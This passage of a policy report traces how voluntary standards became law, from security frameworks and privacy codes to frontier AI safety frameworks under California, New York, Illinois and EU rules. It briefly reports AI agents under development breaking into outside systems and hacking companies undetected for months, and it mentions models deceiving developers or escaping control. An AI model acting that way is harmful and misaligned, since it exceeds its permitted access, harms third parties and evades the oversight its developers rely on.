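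Nevada had a safe harbour in 2010, before Ohio passed the law that Vorys called the first of its kind. Nevada's law requires businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the card industry's security standard, and protects those that do from damages after a breach. This is a clearer case of hardening than anything that has happened to NIST's framework, because an industry wrote the standard and a state made it compulsory.

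The NIST framework is still voluntary for most of the companies it was written for. No general law requires a private company to follow it, even one that runs a power station. The company's regulator may impose other security rules, and a customer or insurer may ask it to follow the framework.

### The plan for privacy codes

The White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012) proposed seven rights for consumers. People should control their data, get clear information about its use, and be able to see and correct their records. Companies should keep the data secure, collect only what they need, use it in ways that fit the context in which people gave it, and be accountable for following these principles.

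The Commerce Department would bring companies, privacy advocates and officials together to turn these rights into codes for particular kinds of business. No company had to adopt a code, but if one did so publicly and then broke it, the FTC could treat the broken promise as a deceptive practice under existing law. The FTC would look favourably on companies that kept to a code.

For example, a social network might sign a code that required it to tell users prominently if it passed their profiles to data brokers. If it then passed them on without that notice, the FTC could take action. A rival that had never signed would not be bound by the code, though it might still face action if its own privacy policy was misleading. The privacy codes would have been legally enforceable against signatories from the start, unlike NIST's framework, but there was no strong means of getting companies to sign.

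To solve that problem, the administration asked Congress for a law that would let the FTC and state attorneys general enforce the seven rights directly, with a safe harbour for companies that followed an approved code. A company would have had to respect the rights whether or not it joined a code, but joining one would have reduced its legal risk.

Meanwhile, the talks produced little. In 2013 they led to a code on short privacy notices for mobile apps, and in June 2015 the main consumer groups walked out of talks on facial recognition.

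The White House published a draft bill in early 2015. Liu reports that industry attacked it as a barrier to innovation. Advocacy groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Watchdog, objected that it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored the bill, so it was never formally introduced.

### Were budgets and purchasing the reason?

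The best evidence for Liu's explanation comes from within cybersecurity. Congress failed to pass a security law for private infrastructure in 2012, just as it later failed to pass a privacy law. The framework became binding only in the government's own agencies, where a president could order it. The subject and the framework were the same for agencies and private companies, so a natural explanation for the different outcomes is the difference in who had the power to act.

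Liu's comparison with privacy is less even. Federal agencies had to adopt the cybersecurity framework, which was written for private companies, while most private companies remained free to ignore it. For those companies, both schemes stayed voluntary at the federal level. The government also had no similarly easy way to make the privacy plan binding on agencies, because the plan covered only companies and the Privacy Act of 1974 already governed how agencies handled personal data.

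The White House also had some leverage over privacy through government purchasing. Liu writes that the government "isn't Facebook's customer", but by 2011 it was buying email and office software from Google, and it could have asked suppliers like Google to adopt a privacy code. Those requests would not have reached most data brokers and small apps, so purchasing would still have been a much weaker tool for privacy than for security.

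Federal purchasing doesn't explain the state safe harbours well either. Liu presents them as a further stage of the same process, and the federal endorsement may have helped. But Ohio's law came from a dispute over a data breach, and in 2016, a year before any order bound federal agencies, California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, recommended that companies use a recognised set of security controls to show reasonable security.

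Stronger opposition could also explain why the privacy bill failed. Industry found it too strict and advocates found it too weak, so a change that pleased one side would have upset the other. Companies had little to oppose in NIST's framework, which drew on industry's own standards and imposed no duty on them. Business groups also fought security duties for private infrastructure when Congress considered them in 2012. Opposition therefore seems to have depended partly on whom the rules would bind. An order to federal agencies also needed no vote in Congress, so opponents could not block it there.

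Cost probably mattered more than Liu allows. Better security costs money, but it also protects the company that pays for it. Limits on the use of personal data can reduce advertising income, so companies have as little reason to welcome them as tobacco companies have to welcome limits that cut sales. In 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside checks despite having all the purchasing power it needed, which shows that cost can stop a rule even where the government is the customer.

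State privacy laws show that American legislators could regulate personal data without relying on purchasing. California passed a broad consumer privacy law in 2018, Virginia followed in 2021, and about 20 states had one by 2025. Many of these laws let people see and correct their data, as the 2012 plan proposed. But the White House had drawn on privacy principles that were already well known worldwide, so the overlap is weak evidence that states copied its plan.

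Although these laws came too late to explain why the 2015 draft failed, they have since made a federal law harder to pass. In 2022 a House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californian politicians did not want it to override their state's law.

### The same route for artificial intelligence

States have begun to use voluntary AI standards, chiefly NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, much as Ohio used security frameworks. Fryc surveyed the laws and bills in early 2026:

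| State | What the law or bill does with voluntary standards | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gives companies a defence if they follow NIST's framework or another recognised one | In force |
| California | Makes frontier developers disclose whether and how far they use recognised standards | In force |
| New York | Makes frontier developers disclose how they handle such standards | Passed, not yet in force |
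| Montana | Requires a risk framework that considers outside standards where AI runs critical infrastructure | Passed |
| Colorado | Requires a programme in line with a recognised framework, and offers a defence for following one | Passed, not yet in force; working group proposed removing the references |
| Washington | Would presume that a company following NIST's framework or ISO 42001 complies | Bill |

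Texas's AI law is the closest to Ohio's security law, since a company can ignore the standards and lose only the defence. Montana's law is compulsory but narrow, and a company must consider a standard but need not follow it. Some Illinois bills would go further than California by requiring frontier developers to build recognised standards into their own frameworks. Most of the bills don't settle which standards count, although one in New York would let the attorney general add to the list.

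Proving compliance may be easier for AI than it was for security under Ohio's law, at least for companies that choose ISO 42001, because outside auditors can certify companies against that standard but not against NIST's AI framework.

Following a standard can also help a company when a jury considers punitive damages, because judges often treat compliance as a sign of good faith. Compliance doesn't always help, though. Fryc cites a manufacturer that met industry standards but resisted safer designs because of their cost.

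Liu wants the federal government to repeat what it did with cybersecurity. It would use its position as a major buyer of AI to build on Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. But an agency that adopts a security framework protects its own network, while many of the most serious AI risks arise inside the company developing the model, sometimes before the company has anything to sell. To address those risks, the government would have to write requirements for testing and internal use into its contracts, and a later administration could suspend those requirements, as the Pentagon did with its security checks.

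## AI companies' safety frameworks and the laws that adopted them

NIST, a government agency, wrote the AI framework that Texas and other states refer to in their laws, but AI companies wrote the first frontier AI safety frameworks, beginning with Anthropic in September 2023. Within three years, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring the largest developers to have such a framework, and the EU had put a similar requirement into the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act. The voluntary frameworks have clearly hardened, but the three states let each company write and later revise its own framework, and they left out most of the stricter duties legislators first proposed.

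### What a framework contains

A frontier AI safety framework sets out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. The company chooses which risks to watch for, typically models helping with biological or chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, or escaping human control. For each risk, it defines a threshold, the level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. It tests its models against these thresholds during development and before release. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place before it continues development or releases the model.

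A threshold for biological weapons might be the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known pathogen. The safeguards might include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under such safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold.

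Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, basing it on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic's strictest promise in the policy was to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

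Later that May, at the Seoul summit, governments persuaded 16 companies to commit to the same practice. The companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk they would find intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Other companies signed later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, counts 20 signatories. Only 12 companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

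### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's legislature first tried to go well beyond what companies were doing. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety tests, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected to the shutdown requirement, new liability for harm, and a rule that would have required cloud computing companies to verify their customers' identities.

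Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

The companies' frameworks may have made the veto easier, since most of the leading developers had published one or promised in Seoul to do so. But Newsom's stated objection was to which models the bill covered, and the industry had lobbied hard against the bill. The bill was also unusually strict. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time, and that EU legislators never considered a shutdown duty.

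### What California made compulsory

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) favoured transparency, whistleblower protections and evaluation by outside experts. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on it for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

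In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature was open about taking the idea of safety frameworks from industry. It credited the major developers with voluntarily making them "an industry best practice" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It added that some developers' reporting was not consistent or complete enough, so reporting had to be mandatory. This is much better evidence of hardening than exists for the chemical industry's security code, where the main source was the association that wrote it.

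SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be. A company must explain its approach to outside assessment, for example, but it could apparently comply by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors.

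The Act itself specifies what some of the other duties require. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

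The framework duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so that part of the law originated with the government. The duty covers catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

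### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature initially passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited companies from deploying models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The first draft had also required outside audits, which met fierce opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

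MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes how the amendment repealed the original text and replaced much of it with California's. Legislators even copied the statement of purpose. California's legislature wrote that it wanted more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same sentence with "and" instead of "but". The amendment also removed the ban on dangerous deployments and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave state officials the power to make rules, which might add detail later.

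Illinois went further than either state. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). They must also publish the audit reports with sensitive parts removed (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws otherwise very similar.

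The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. This is useful because outsiders can't see most of what happens inside an AI company. But a company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit easily, just as a chemical plant with a weak security plan could pass the outside check under its industry's code.

### Europe's duty and its optional code

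The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

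According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models had passed 10^26 operations and around fifteen more lay between 10^25 and 10^26. On those numbers, the EU's presumption covers about six times as many models as the American threshold. But companies seldom publish their models' operation counts, so outsiders can't be sure which developers the state laws cover.

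The European duties are broad, and a code of practice published in July 2025 spells them out. Signing is optional, but as with Europe's disinformation code, it makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories of that chapter must have a safety framework, and the code requires more of it than the American laws do. Each company chooses what level of risk is acceptable, but it must do so in advance and go ahead with a model only if the risks stay within that level. It must also use outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. Companies complained that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on reducing technical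 risks, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework".

### The laws compared

The penalties differ even more than the thresholds do.

| Law | In force | Who must have a framework or meet the equivalent duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
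| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers, defined almost as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission names | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that California's framework duty covers. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties in California and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, in Illinois.

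The next table shows which elements lawmakers took up and which they dropped.

| Element | Seoul commitments | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (final) | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company must withhold a model if the risk is too high | Yes, as a promise | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
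| Ability to shut models down | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Outside checks | Optional | Yearly audit | Company discloses whether it used them | Company discloses whether it used them | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | None | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

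None of the three state laws requires companies to withhold a dangerous model. This is their most striking omission, because the companies had already promised in Seoul to do so.

California also came close to requiring audits. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

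The similarity of these documents does not prove that lawmakers copied the companies. CSIS thinks the documents developed together, because many of the same people worked on them. Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 before he took up his role on the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired another of the code's working groups and helped write the California report. The same few companies commented on every draft. For SB 53, however, California's findings do prove that lawmakers drew on the companies' frameworks, and legislators in New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's.

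### When a company rewrites its own rules

SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own safety framework, so every firm promise in the framework carries legal risk. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

Suppose one developer writes that two independent laboratories will test each new model for biological risks before release, and another writes that it will consider outside testing where appropriate. If both then release a model without outside testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to copy the second company's wording.

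SB 53 lets a company weaken its safety framework without an official's approval. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The 30 days could leave a gap. On a literal reading, a company could drop its promise of outside tests on 1 March, release an untested model on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. The attorney general might argue that the old framework, still on the company's website, had misled people, since the Act forbids materially false statements about compliance. But the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and no court has ruled on how these provisions interact.

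New York's amended Act also requires a review at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois audits could make it harder for a company to hide departures from its framework, but an auditor checking compliance would have no obvious ground to object to a change the company had properly published.

Anthropic's decision of February 2026 shows how little the law restricts such changes. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company removed its unilateral commitment to pause, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. Anthropic published the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and explained it, as SB 53 required if the policy was the company's framework under the Act.

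The pause commitment may never have been binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover certain subjects, but not to include every safety promise the company makes. A developer can therefore make modest commitments in the required framework and more ambitious ones elsewhere, though it still can't make false statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

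Anthropic had a reason for its change beyond legal caution, and there is no evidence that SB 53 prompted it. But the Act gives companies the same incentive to promise less that online platforms had before audits of Europe's disinformation code began.

Under Europe's rules, a company gains less by weakening its framework. A signatory of the code has to record how and why it changed its framework and send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. More importantly, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is in the AI Act itself. A company that deletes a safeguard still has that duty, and the Commission could decide that the remaining safeguards are inadequate. How strict the Commission will be is unknown.

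Publishing a safety framework has some value even when the company is free to change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. A company covered by SB 53 must now give a public reason for any material change to its framework, and journalists, employees and customers can judge that reason. The managers of Responsible Care relied on roughly the same pressure, but from a narrower audience.

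### Early evidence on compliance

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, so there has been little time for enforcement. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly reports on safety incidents starting in January 2027, and the Act requires it to present the incidents in aggregate and leave out names.

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were required only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If companies can defend themselves by citing ambiguity in their own frameworks, they have a reason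 to write them vaguely.

A more serious test came that summer, when AI models under development attacked the systems of other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the companies had not released these models. The harm came from badly designed experiments. Some AI agents had been hacking other companies undetected for months, according to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

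SB 53 deals only partly with events like these. The published reports on new models are due at release, so they come too late. Companies must cover internal use in their frameworks and in the summaries they send to the state, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A developer whose model broke into another company's computers and injured nobody might not have to report it. Newsom evidently saw this problem, because in his order of 18 September he asked for advice on widening the definition to include these incidents.

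The EU has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines. But the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover accidents like those that summer. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

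CSIS collects the grades that several groups have given the companies' voluntary efforts. One review of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave the highest-scoring company 34 per cent. The graders chose their own standards, which are stricter than anything in the state laws, so a company can score badly and still comply fully with those laws.

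Companies sometimes do more than the law requires. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only vetted organisations access to its Mythos model, rather than releasing it to the public, because the model could find software vulnerabilities. This was consistent with the Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models. As CSIS points out, no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and a competitor might have decided differently.

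### A floor or a ceiling?

Supporters of the state laws think industry practice gave lawmakers a minimum standard to build on. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, the laws hold developers to their own safety commitments while officials learn what works. If a legislature had written detailed tests into law in 2023, it would probably have chosen bad ones.

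*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) makes a similar case in more detail. Governments may entrench poor rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and says it should not be the last.

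California requires no outside audit, and many of its disclosures come from the companies themselves, so for now the state has to trust companies more than it can verify what they report. In September 2026 it passed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Moses notes that neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor.

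Others think industry practice became a ceiling on what the law requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a stricter federal law, argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is a fair description of the state laws but less so of the EU's, which requires companies to reduce systemic risks, though they have a large say in what counts as enough.

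The history of the bills also supports the idea of a ceiling. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. It suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", since the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. Leading companies now support the result. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, welcomed the three state laws as progress towards a common baseline. A company that already has a framework loses little from such a law and can use it to argue against stricter ones.

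Companies' own proposals and frameworks did not completely limit what the law could require. SB 53 makes companies describe their measures to protect models from theft, which Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law did not include. Illinois then passed the audit requirements that California and New York had dropped. Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, courts could also require more than a company's own framework does.

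The hacking incidents have since led California to reconsider the question. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom's September order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order asked officials to study auditors based inside AI laboratories, independent checks on safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

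*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents officials' recommendations, which go well beyond any company's framework. The state, rather than the companies, would set minimum safety standards, independent bodies would test models throughout their development, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

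These proposals would make SB 53 the floor its supporters describe. They are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and a new governor will decide. If the proposals pass, California will have based the first version of the law on the companies' frameworks, then revised it more because of the companies' accidents than because of those frameworks.

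## Pledges to governments by AI companies, and the laws not passed

Leading AI companies have made promises to two presidents since 2023 about the safety of their models, but no federal statute has yet made those promises binding. California, New York and Illinois wrote AI companies' safety frameworks into law.

### What companies promised in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to report on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society and support work on problems such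 as climate change.

The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Such regulation partly arrived in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government their safety test results and how they protected the models' weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the companies' commitments.

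In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards for reporting flaws. They answered these from what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

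OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, although it had signed a year after the first group. The average score was 53 per cent.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92 per cent. That average is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent, still better than on any other commitment. The lowest average, 17 per cent, was for protecting model weights, on which 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

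These scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. They rely only on the companies' own documents, so a company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would have received no credit for it. The companies had not promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some secrecy about security is also sensible, though for each security question at least one company had published something.

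The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed any company's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments already suited its business better. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the companies, and some of the promises were too vague to check. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

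### A voluntary review before release

The Trump administration's first scheme of this kind was Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Certain frontier developers may give the government limited access to a new model for a short time before release, so officials can look for national security and cybersecurity risks. The order also created a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity. It set up neither a general regulatory system nor a safe harbour, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026).

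Companies can decline the review, but the government can pressure them in other ways. On 12 June, within days of the order, it took export control action over the cyber abilities of Anthropic's latest models. A developer considering refusing a review might well wonder whether it would face similar action.

BBB National Programs argues that a review lets officials and companies learn about risks, but that accountability also needs published standards, independent evaluation and a way to check that companies keep their promises. It runs the American advertising industry's self-regulation, so it has an interest in recommending independent self-regulation, but the distinction is fair.

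The scheme was also hard for outsiders to follow. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration had responded haphazardly to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and that basic questions about the order remained open (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The following month, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models because Congress needed it while working on a law.

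### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Pressure on AI companies had grown by September, after they disclosed several cases of their models breaking into outside systems and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match this. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without making similar commitments. Four subscribers to AI services then sued, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The chemical and advertising industries had also worried about antitrust law when they wrote their codes.

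On 29 September, Trump signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Earlier that month he had called AI safety warnings a "hoax". According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the commitment has four main points, and a White House task force set a deadline for each in December.

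| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An internal team to oversee safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent outside auditors | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | 31 January 2027 |
| An independent committee to review the findings | 31 January 2027 |

The Joint Commitment calls for more on audits than California or New York does, and it does so a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. But Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit, while the Joint Commitment has no penalties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the commitment "morally binding". LaCasse writes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

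One existing law might give the pledge some force, because the FTC could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, as with the Obama administration's privacy codes. However, Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

The pledge allows for a later law. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), its text includes the words "it may make sense to codify these steps". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta likewise told reporters that the pledge was a start.

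### The bill that failed the same day

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made safety reviews compulsory. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

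Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, so its failure shows little about how many senators supported it.

Cruz told the Senate that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and warned against legislating in haste. He was working on a different bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. None of the reasons Roll Call reports concerned the companies' pledge.

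Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching enormous stock market listings would regulate themselves if doing so hurt their share price. Some Republicans also wanted a law. Josh Hawley called for compulsory testing of models before release. Thom Tillis seemed to see the companies' promises as a basis for legislation. He suggested finding out which "self-imposed regs" the industry could accept, then perhaps adding some form of certification.

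### Overriding the states

Cruz's complaint about state laws is part of a longer campaign for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed.

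Trump then acted without Congress in December 2025, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. Because a president can't cancel a state's law by order, he also asked officials to draft a proposal for Congress. The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Sen. Mark R. Warner thought it took some steps in the right direction but lacked "significant substance", according to his office's *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

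A Senate draft from September 2026 offered more in exchange for overriding state AI laws. It would have placed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, Congress had not passed this or any other general override, so the state laws still stood.

The case for a single national rule is reasonable, since developers offer the same model in every state and a federal law could cover companies that no state has the staff to supervise. But on frontier safety, the patchwork of state laws is less of a problem than Cruz suggests, because the three laws are so similar.

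The effect of preemption depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. Suppose Congress barred states from regulating frontier AI safety and created no federal duty, on the grounds that the companies had already made a Joint Commitment. California could no longer fine a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, and the audits in Illinois would never begin. Developers that signed the commitment would still have promised the president to hire auditors, but they could drop that promise without breaking any law. Large developers that never signed, such as Microsoft and Amazon, would not have made the promise at all. The companies' frameworks, which state law had made binding, would be voluntary again for developers operating only in the United States.

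The pledge could not preempt state law by itself, because it has no legal effect on the states. It would help politically, by letting supporters of preemption argue that removing state law did not leave a gap. The September draft, by contrast, would have replaced companies' state disclosure rules with a federal duty that might well have been stricter.

### A stage on the way to law, or a substitute for it?

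Wildeford considers voluntary commitments a stage on the way to law. Wildeford favours starting with them because good rules for a new technology are hard to write in advance, and a practice that companies have tried gives lawmakers evidence that a rule based on it would work. Wildeford expects governments to step in when too few companies follow the best practice or when it proves inadequate. The average score on the 2023 commitments was 53 per cent, so the time for governments to step in had arguably come by the end of 2024.

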